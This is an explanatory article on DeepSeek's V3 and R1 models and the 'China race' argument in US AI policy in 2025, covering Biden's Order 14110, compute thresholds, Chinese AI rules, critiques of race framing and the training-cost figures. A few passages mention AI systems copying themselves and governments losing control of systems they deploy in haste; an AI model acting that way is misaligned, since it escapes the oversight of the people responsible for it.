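# DeepSeek and the China race argument in US AI policy, 2025

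## DeepSeek's models and US AI policy in January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company, based in Hangzhou, that develops large language models, which are programs that learn to produce language from vast quantities of text. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. Within about a week, American politicians, investors and company heads were citing R1 in arguments about how the United States should govern AI. One argument that recurred through the year was that rules on American developers slow them down but not their Chinese rivals, so the United States loses its lead. Officials and companies used this argument in disputes over a revoked executive order, chip exports, the White House's AI Action Plan and state AI laws. Whether DeepSeek's release changed any of those policies depends partly on what the company had built and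 partly on what the US government had already decided.

### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used AI to make trading decisions. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that as early as 2021, Liang had begun buying chips by the thousand from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. The United States first restricted such sales to China in October 2022. Liang hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Mok, a researcher at Stanford, thinks it unlikely that the Chinese state planned the company's rise. Specialists already knew of DeepSeek, which had released its first language model in November 2023 and set off a price war among Chinese AI firms with its V2 model in 2024.

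V3, a very large conventional language model, followed in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how a model behaves, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Its designers divided the model's layers into 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects eight of them for each token. This "mixture of experts" design saves a great deal of computing. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google had already used the design for translation in 2020 and that DeepSeek had published its own approach a year before R1.

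The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported performance comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models from the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic, though V3 trailed both on factual questions in English. DeepSeek also reported the training cost that made it famous, $5.576 million, which covers chip time for the final training run but not the research before it.

R1 is a reasoning model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts answering at once, it first works through the problem in writing, trying steps, checking them and sometimes starting again. This takes extra computing on every question but brings large gains in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI had introduced the approach in 2024 with its o1 model, which it kept closed. R1 reached comparable reasoning performance and was released openly. *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists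 this among the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

DeepSeek made R1 out of V3 by reinforcement learning, that is, training by trial and reward. The company's researchers describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), beginning with an experimental version called R1-Zero:

1. The model produced 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. A program scored every attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. It did not grade the working.
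3. The training algorithm compared each score with the average for the group, scaled the difference by how widely the scores varied, and adjusted the parameters so that better-than-average attempts became more likely.

The researchers supplied no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage. The model's responses still grew longer, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training for R1 itself, some of them to make the model helpful and harmless.

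DeepSeek published the weights (parameters) of both V3 and R1. Sinofsky and Casado noted in *DeepSeek* (2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that R1 came under the MIT license, a permissive software license. Anyone with sufficient hardware could run the model, alter it and build products on it without using DeepSeek's own service, which stores its users' data in China. Neither DeepSeek nor a government could recall copies already in circulation. The American search company Perplexity ran DeepSeek's models on servers in the United States and Europe, and Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalog. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes new model variants that outside researchers had built from DeepSeek's published weights by mid-2025.

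### Federal policy at the change of president

The United States had no general AI statute in January 2025. Federal policy rested largely on executive orders, which are presidential instructions to government agencies that the next president can cancel. Joe Biden had signed the main one, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in October of that year. Its eight principles covered the safety of AI systems, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Most of its detailed provisions set tasks and deadlines for federal departments. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to government. The order's best-known requirement for companies was that developers of the largest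 models report on their training and safety tests.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other Biden-era measures, including orders on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and sanctions relating to the West Bank. The reasons Trump gave concern diversity programmes, the border and climate regulation. The text mentions AI only in the title of the cancelled order and does not mention China. Before Trump's inauguration, observers had already expected him to cancel the AI order, according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

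Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The text in the Federal Register (2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gives senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan to that end. It also orders a review of all agency actions taken under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend or rewrite any that conflicted with the new policy. The order does not mention China or DeepSeek. The White House released the resulting plan on 23 July, according to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

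### The sequence from 20 to 31 January

The public reaction to DeepSeek built up over the following weekend.

- 20 January: DeepSeek released R1. Trump took office and revoked Order 14110. Later that week he announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI data centres involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.
- 23 January: Trump signed Order 14179.
- 24 January: Neal Khosla, an American entrepreneur, posted that DeepSeek was a Chinese state operation which faked its low costs in order to damage US companies.
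- 25 and 26 January: Over the weekend DeepSeek's chatbot app, which according to The Week (2025) had been available since 10 January, overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. On the Sunday the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a post that Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the next morning.
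- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors took fright at the Chinese competition. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in US history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". David Sacks, the investor whom Trump had made his AI adviser, wrote that the model proved Trump right to have rescinded Biden's order.
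- 28 January: Nvidia's shares recovered by about 9%. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that China was catching up and that Congress needed the warning.
- 31 January: The Federal Register published Order 14179, eight days after Trump had signed it.

Trump cancelled Biden's order on the day R1 came out, and signed the new one before the app topped the charts, before share prices fell and before any of the official statements. This does not entirely rule out DeepSeek's influence on the second order, since V3 had been public for about a month and an adviser drafting the text could have had DeepSeek in mind. But nothing in the wording suggests this, and Sacks's defence of the revocation came a week after it.

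Some press coverage added to the confusion over dates. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, put R1's release in December and attributed V3's training cost to it. A reader who took that date from Fortune on 28 January could easily have assumed that R1 was already out when the White House acted.

At the end of January, politicians still disagreed about how US policy should respond to DeepSeek. Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, a law firm's briefing from that week, collects the first responses. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted stronger export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips abroad. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House task force on AI, said companies needed clarity soon. Trump threatened tariffs on chips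 from Taiwan, but he also described DeepSeek's cheaper methods as "very much a positive development". The lawyers at Mintz thought the episode called Trump's deregulatory course into question because it strengthened those in his camp who favoured tighter controls. They saw no sign that Congress would hurry new AI legislation.

### Race framing and the Sputnik comparison

Most of these statements use race framing, describing AI policy mainly as a contest with China that the United States must win. This framing is older than R1. The chip restrictions of October 2022 already reflected the view that Chinese access to computing power was a danger. Shortly before leaving office, Biden tightened them with a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy, meant to close indirect routes into China. His 2023 order also cited a need for the United States "to lead in this moment", but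 his idea of leadership was broader and included building safeguards and promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Trump's order of 23 January kept the ambition to lead, renamed it dominance, and left out the safeguards and the cooperation. All of this was in place before DeepSeek's app topped the charts. The app added a vivid example, a Chinese product that Americans were downloading faster than ChatGPT.

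Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, drew the parallel with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. The launch is usually said to have alarmed the United States into action, but Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, argues in Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* that the alarm grew more slowly. At a press conference the week after the launch, reporters asked President Eisenhower a couple of questions about the satellite and then moved on to school desegregation in Little Rock. Launius argues that people became seriously worried only after the Soviets had orbited a dog in November and an American rocket had exploded on live television in December.

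The United States responded to Sputnik with a large expansion of government. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson heard 73 expert witnesses in six weeks. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* dates the creation of the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, to 7 February 1958. NASA's *65 Years Ago* relates that Eisenhower signed the law founding NASA on 29 July and that the agency opened on 1 October. Between those two dates, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to train more scientists and engineers. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), an essay by a partner at Andreessen's own firm, called the effort an "expensive crash program". This precedent of new agencies and public money gives little support to the idea that a country should answer a foreign rival by removing rules at home. Andreessen's post recommended no policy, which may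 be why people with different policies in mind could take up the phrase "Sputnik moment". A year later the technology writer Siegler, in *DeepSought*, judged it a Sputnik moment "that sputtered", although he still thought it an important lesson.

The events of 2025 resemble one episode from the Sputnik years more than they resemble the launch itself. When news of the launch arrived, the Senate committee responsible for education was already considering an education bill. According to the introduction to the oral history *Stewart E. McClure*, McClure, the committee's chief clerk, suggested that the bill would stand a better chance if its backers presented it as a defence measure, and the National Defense Education Act grew out of his memo. Sputnik gave people who already wanted an education bill a more persuasive way to present it.

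### Four questions for each policy

The same thing could have happened with DeepSeek, and a speech that cites R1 in favour of a policy cannot settle whether it did. Four questions help to tell the possibilities apart:

1. Had officials already settled the policy before DeepSeek's rise in late January 2025?
2. Did the people arguing for it name DeepSeek, or only China in general?
3. Did the content of the policy change afterwards?
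4. Did the argument prevail, in the sense that those who used it got what they asked for?

McClure's bill was under discussion before Sputnik's launch, but its passage was not assured. Its backers then tied it to the Soviet threat, and it became law. Sputnik plausibly affected whether the bill passed, but how much it changed the bill's provisions is a separate question. By contrast, Trump had revoked Order 14110 before anyone used DeepSeek to defend the revocation.

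Mentions of DeepSeek are an imperfect measure of its influence on policy. An official may say "China" with DeepSeek in mind, and a company may simply add DeepSeek's name to a request it has been making for years. If a policy's text changed soon after January in the direction that those citing DeepSeek had urged, that is better evidence of influence than any number of mentions.

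## The claim that DeepSeek proved deregulation right

A week after Trump revoked Order 14110, David Sacks defended the decision, but he claimed only that R1 had proved Trump right. A decision can turn out to be right for reasons nobody had in mind at the time. Whether this one was right depends on what the order required of American companies, what China requires of its own, and how much the American lead is worth.

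### What Sacks, Trump and Vance said

On 27 January 2025, Sacks wrote on X that R1 showed the AI race "will be very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He added in brackets, "Obviously not." Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes the post alongside one by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Wang also called DeepSeek a wake-up call, but he advised racing faster and tightening export controls on chips.

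Sacks expanded on the post in a Fox News interview on 28 January. He put the American lead at three to six months. He said the order had imposed "over 100 pages of burdens and regulations" and seemed to belong to a world without global competition, and that China would win if the United States hamstrung its companies. The fullest quotation comes from MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign site. In the same interview Sacks gave two explanations of how China had caught up, neither of which has much to do with federal reporting rules. One was distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which he said DeepSeek had done with OpenAI's models. The other was complacency. He said American companies had "wasted a lot of time" on diversity programmes, according to Fox's report of the interview, which the Starkville Daily News reprinted as *There is a 'wake-up call' for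 US to be the leader*.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, went further than Sacks by blaming DeepSeek's progress on Biden's AI policies. He said they had "impeded" American leadership for four years, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025).

Trump discussed deregulation and DeepSeek in the same speech, at a dinner for House Republicans in Miami on 27 January, but did not say that one justified the other. According to the official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), he said he had revoked Biden's "destructive artificial intelligence regulations" so that companies could concentrate on being the best and not on being "woken". He presented the revocation as part of a week of deregulation that also covered energy and cars. He called DeepSeek's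 cheaper method "a positive", since American companies would adopt it and spend less for the same result, though he added that nobody really knew whether the reports were true. His "wake-up call" remark came in the same passage. When a reporter asked on another occasion whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development", according to a transcript by the Internet Governance Project, a research group.

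JD Vance, the vice-president, set out the administration's approach at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). His reasons were mostly economic. He argued that restrictions would favour established companies over newcomers, and that an open regulatory environment had attracted investment. He said the world might spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, and that more than half would probably go to the United States. His examples of bad rules were the EU's Digital Services Act and its privacy law, the GDPR, whose compliance costs, he said, had led some small firms to block European users.

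Vance discussed foreign rivals separately. In *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Grabien's extract from the speech, he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces. He said the US would block such efforts and warned European governments against partnerships with these regimes. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that admired the speech, described it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of European-style regulation. Unlike Sacks's case against regulation, Vance's did not depend on China.

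### The argument in four premises

Put together, the post and the interview amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. US rules slow American developers by enough to matter.
3. China places no comparable burden on its own developers.
4. Losing the lead would cost the United States more than the rules protect.

If all four hold, the United States has good reason to remove the rules. R1 is direct evidence only for the first. The quality of a Chinese model does not show how much time American engineers spent on federal paperwork, what Chinese regulators demand or what harm the American rules might prevent.

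The argument is also older than DeepSeek. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the general doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice". The paper points out that the doctrine assumes the extra speed from deregulation will produce a lasting lead, an assumption its supporters seldom state.

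### Whether China was close behind

Sacks had good grounds for comparing R1 with OpenAI's o1, a model about four months old. That week, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as the company said, and Republican Senator John Cornyn passed on a suggestion that China might be lying. Outsiders could not easily check the training cost, but anyone could download R1 and test it, so users would soon have exposed a false claim about its abilities.

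A close rival can be a reason against deregulating as well as for it. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which tracked the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote. The American lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over the same period the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. If those advantages could not stop the lead from shrinking, the time American companies would save by not filing reports is unlikely to do so.

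Abiri attributes the convergence to how easily AI know-how spreads. Developers openly released about two-thirds of 2023's foundation models (large general-purpose models). Researchers change employers and countries, and 47% of the top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Costs also fall quickly, so a company that starts later pays much less for the same capability.

Sacks could reply that a lead of a few months is still worth having, even if it needs constant renewal, and that a country that slows down would lose it. This reply has some force, especially if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, because a small head start could then grow. But as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. DeepSeek had shown that it could reproduce o1's abilities within months of seeing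 that they were possible, but not that it could develop such abilities first.

### What Order 14110 required of companies

Sacks's "100 pages" mostly assigned tasks to federal departments. The text in the Federal Register (2023) required the Commerce Department to write testing guidelines, the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating models, and the Treasury to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. These passages did not require American AI laboratories to do anything.

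The duties on laboratories stood in section 4.2. Using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, the order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, and the company's protection of the process against sophisticated attackers;
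- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, together with any steps the company had taken in response.

Until the Commerce Department had written guidance for such tests, companies had to report any tests they had already run for certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order did not require a licence, government approval before release or a waiting period.

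Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The cluster rule began at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take just under twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

V3 fell well short of it. Engineers estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, by counting about six operations for each parameter and each token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, come from running the token through the model. The other four come from working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. For V3, only the 37 billion parameters active for a given token count. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

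6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one-thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The formula is rough, but no plausible correction would raise the total that far. Even if all 671 billion parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. To reach it, the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use about 29 times as much computing as V3's own training.

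An American company that had built V3 or R1 would therefore not have had to report the model to the government. The order did not stop American laboratories from doing what DeepSeek did. It applied to models trained with at least 30 times as much computation. Only very rich companies could afford to train such models, and writing reports costs them little compared with training. In his post, Sacks cites no model that the order had delayed. The $109 billion of private investment in 2024 also came while the order was in force, although nobody can say how much more there would have been without it.

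A better defence of Sacks is that the order could have led to stricter rules. The Commerce Department was to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis", so it could have lowered the threshold. DeepSeek's efficiency would have given it a reason to, since a threshold that misses a model as capable as R1 is too high. The order also told senior officials to take steps to "mandate" AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and encouraged independent regulators to consider doing the same. A laboratory deciding in 2024 what to build for 2026 had to allow for the possibility that the government would move from requiring reports to requiring tests, and then permission. Small companies tend to suffer most from such uncertainty because they have few lawyers, as Vance said of the GDPR.

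This is a reasonable worry, but it concerns rules that did not yet exist. The mandatory guidelines would initially have bound infrastructure operators, not model developers. Fear of future rules also cannot explain why DeepSeek had caught up by January 2025, which Sacks had already attributed to distillation and complacency. Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation because clear duties reduce uncertainty. Much of the research cited for this concerns environmental rules, where reviewers have found generally small effects on competitiveness. It is weak evidence about whether AI regulation helps or slows innovation.

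Sacks was also wrong that Biden's officials had ignored global competition when they wrote the order. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to verify the identity of foreign account holders. American companies would have borne the burden, but the purpose was to monitor foreign developers, including Chinese ones. The Biden administration had already restricted chip sales to China a year before the order. Transformer quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Biden's officials cared about the race as much as Sacks did, but they tried to win it mainly by slowing China down.

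### What China required of DeepSeek

Meyer corrected Sacks's "Obviously not" in Fortune within a day, noting that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. The main set is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. The measures require a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also put it through a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. These rules applied to DeepSeek's chatbot, a general-purpose service open to the Chinese public.

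The Measures also require labels on generated images and video. Further labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text and require hidden marks in a file's metadata. These rules came too late to bear on Sacks's claim, but they added to the burden on Chinese companies in the same year that American officials were describing those companies as free of such burdens.

For a model the size of V3, then, China's rules were stricter than Order 14110, the opposite of what Sacks suggested. The order's reporting duty would not have applied to V3. In China, DeepSeek had to meet the regulator's security and content requirements to lawfully offer the same model to the public as a chatbot.

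Sacks's premise can still be defended, however, because the two regimes regulate different things. China's rules apply to products for the public and leave research and internal use largely alone. A Chinese laboratory can train whatever it likes and deal with the regulator when it launches a service. The rules mainly address political speech, and they contain no equivalent of the American duty to report large training runs and tests for dangerous abilities. Chinese officials have also relaxed the rules to help the industry. The draft Interim Measures would have required every service to get a licence in advance and held companies to an unrealistic standard of truthfulness, but the final version dropped both requirements. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that this leniency is strategic and may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over their American and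 European competitors.

So the premise is false if it means that China does not regulate its AI companies, but defensible if it means that China does little to restrict the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The defensible version helps Sacks less, because DeepSeek reached the level of o1 under rules that, for its public product, were stricter than anything Order 14110 imposed. DeepSeek might have been quicker without those rules. But if Chinese content controls did not keep it from catching up, it is hard to believe that a reporting duty held American companies back.

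US export controls were also an obstacle for DeepSeek but not for American laboratories. According to Meyer, the company said that access to chips was its greatest bottleneck. A comparison of the burdens on Chinese and American laboratories is therefore incomplete if it omits export controls.

### Whether losing the lead would cost more than the rules protect

Sacks told Fox that it should be "unacceptable to any American" to live in a world where China outcompeted the United States in AI and took the economic and military benefits. Others have given fuller reasons, starting from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most able people. If such systems took over improving AI, progress might accelerate so sharply that a country with a head start of a few months would soon be years ahead. It could use that time to build better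 weapons and cyberattack tools, and perhaps to make its position permanent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. On this view, even a slight delay would be a strong reason to oppose a reporting rule.

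But people who value the lead have argued for different ways to keep it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner did not use the security case mainly to argue for lifting safety rules. Transformer reports that Amodei used it to argue for tighter chip controls, and Aschenbrenner for spending a trillion dollars on computing and power. Marc Andreessen did use it to argue against safety regulation, in an essay that called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

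The premise that a few months could decide everything is particularly difficult for the Trump administration because it depends on AGI arriving soon, which several of Trump's advisers reject. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks has described winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a contest for markets. That contest is important, since countries that build on Chinese chips and models may come to depend on them. But a company can lose customers and win them back, so there is much less reason to accept extra risk to gain a few months. Trump's remark that cheaper Chinese methods were good news fits this calmer view better than it fits Sacks's.

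The government would have learned from the required reports, perhaps before release, if a new model could help make a biological weapon or find flaws in widely used software. Abiri argues that deregulation damages security in the near, medium and long term. At first, companies without disclosure duties or liability leave more room for cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually governments in a hurry may deploy systems they cannot control. Abiri adds that rivals will soon have whatever the leader has built, because abilities spread so fast. Sacks's own account of distillation supports this point. If DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models, then faster American progress gives later rivals more to learn from.

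Some scholars think talk of a race is itself dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, has argued this most persistently. In a May 2025 paper he called the race story "the most dangerous fiction", and his article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reads, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." According to the same passage, many of the people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investments or looser regulation, and the real race is among American companies.

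An article in Transformer, written by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, sets out evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI. It focuses on using AI in industry to support growth and help deal with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. It has not pooled the country's scarce computing power in one programme, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. The article also cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

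Talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, because neither government can see what the other's laboratories are doing and each has to plan for the worst. If American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese leaders have reason to speed up, and American officials then see that response as proof of the race. There are small signs of this. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, seven years after Altman had said China had one. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the White House's new AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made things more difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules.

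*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks. First, the United States might lose the race it had started. Second, the race might cause a war. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and because nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles, both sides may believe that they would win, or fear that the other is about to disarm them. Third, both governments might cut safety work to save time and lose control of the systems they were building, in which case neither would win. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should therefore avoid provoking it.

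The critics disagree about China. Abiri finds a similar dynamic in Beijing, where Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to seize the "high ground" in core AI technologies and in April 2025 called AI a strategic technology. Foreign scholars know very little about how Chinese leaders make decisions, so the critics' readings depend on public documents and speeches. The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, have all said they aim for AGI, even if they spend far less on it than American companies do. A Chinese laboratory could also develop a dangerous capability without a state order. Evidence that Altman or Andreessen profits from the race story does not make the story wrong.

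The criticism does weaken the fourth premise as Sacks used it. He treated the harm from losing the lead as fixed and the rules as the only thing that could change. If racing makes China race harder, the burden of competing depends partly on what the United States does, and safety rules help preserve the chance that both countries slow down together. Nobody has measured that chance. A reader who thinks it negligible and expects AGI within a few years can still accept the premise. That reader should also want strong protection for American model weights, one of the subjects Order 14110 required companies to report on.

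### The revocation and the order of June 2026

Trump had decided to revoke Biden's AI order before DeepSeek's rise, so the DeepSeek argument could not have influenced that decision. Sacks and Cruz named DeepSeek or answered questions about it when they attacked Biden's policy, but the revocation did not change as a result. Trump also did not revoke everything Biden had done on AI. He left in place, for the time being, a separate Biden order on building data centres.

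The argument had more effect sixteen months later, when fear of Chinese competition shortened a planned government review of AI models but did not eliminate it. By the spring of 2026, Trump's officials had drafted an order asking developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, so that it could test their usefulness for cyberattack and defence. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, states that the White House pulled the draft on 21 May, reportedly because Trump feared it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. The draft would have asked for up to 90 days' access before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set the period at 30 days before a model's release to other "trusted partners", according to the text in the Federal Register.

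The new order is voluntary, whereas Biden's required companies to report. But it goes deeper for companies that take part, because officials examine the model itself rather than the company's account of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Order 14110, though the emphasis has moved from general safety to cybersecurity. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Section 4.2 of Biden's order did not give the government that power.

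## The claim that DeepSeek matched US labs for six million dollars

Sacks relied on R1's quality when he defended the revocation of Order 14110, but investors and journalists were more struck by how little it seemed to have cost. News stories in late January 2025 reported a cost of about $6 million and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. DeepSeek had published a figure of that size, but it covers only one part of the work on V3, the model underneath R1. If the comparison had been sound, money and chips would have given the United States very little protection against a talented rival.

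### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

The figure comes from a small table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek's researchers counted chip-hours, each of them an hour's work by one Nvidia H800 processor, in three stages of training:

- 2,664,000 hours of pre-training, in which the model learned from a vast body of text;
- 119,000 hours of further training to let it handle longer documents;
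- 5,000 hours of post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant.

They then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = 2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so it did not pay this rent. The cluster finished the pre-training in just under two months. The sum estimates what the same work would have cost a customer who rented the chips.

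The researchers said that the total leaves out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which developers change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Since they counted only chip time, the total also omits salaries and data collection. A less obvious omission is the cost of building an early model in the R1 series, whose outputs V3 learned from during post-training. The five thousand hours counted for post-training are far too few to have included building that model, if it was anything like R1.

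The reported number of GPU hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to a model with V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. But these formulas depend on the amount of training text, which has to be known or reasonably assumed. Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify V3's size but not how much text it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it said, the true cost would have been about double.

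In January 2025 nobody outside DeepSeek knew what R1 itself had cost, because the company's first paper on it gave no figure. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. The company published the cost that September in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It had trained the experimental R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. Preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, which brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 per chip-hour. This again leaves out preliminary work, such as trials on a smaller model with older chips.

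The final training of V3 and R1 cost $5.87 million in total, so "about six million" is a fair description of that training alone. The smaller figure for R1 soon caused confusion too. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000, although the article explains that this was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

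### A training run and a company's budget

On the day Nvidia's shares fell, the investor Gavin Baker objected to the comparison with American spending. Fortune (2025) quoted his view that a laboratory could train a model like R1 for $6 million only if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research and had access to much larger clusters. Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million, which covered only V3's final training run, to the price of one part on a product's bill of materials. They pointed out that Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet but was raising billions because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff.

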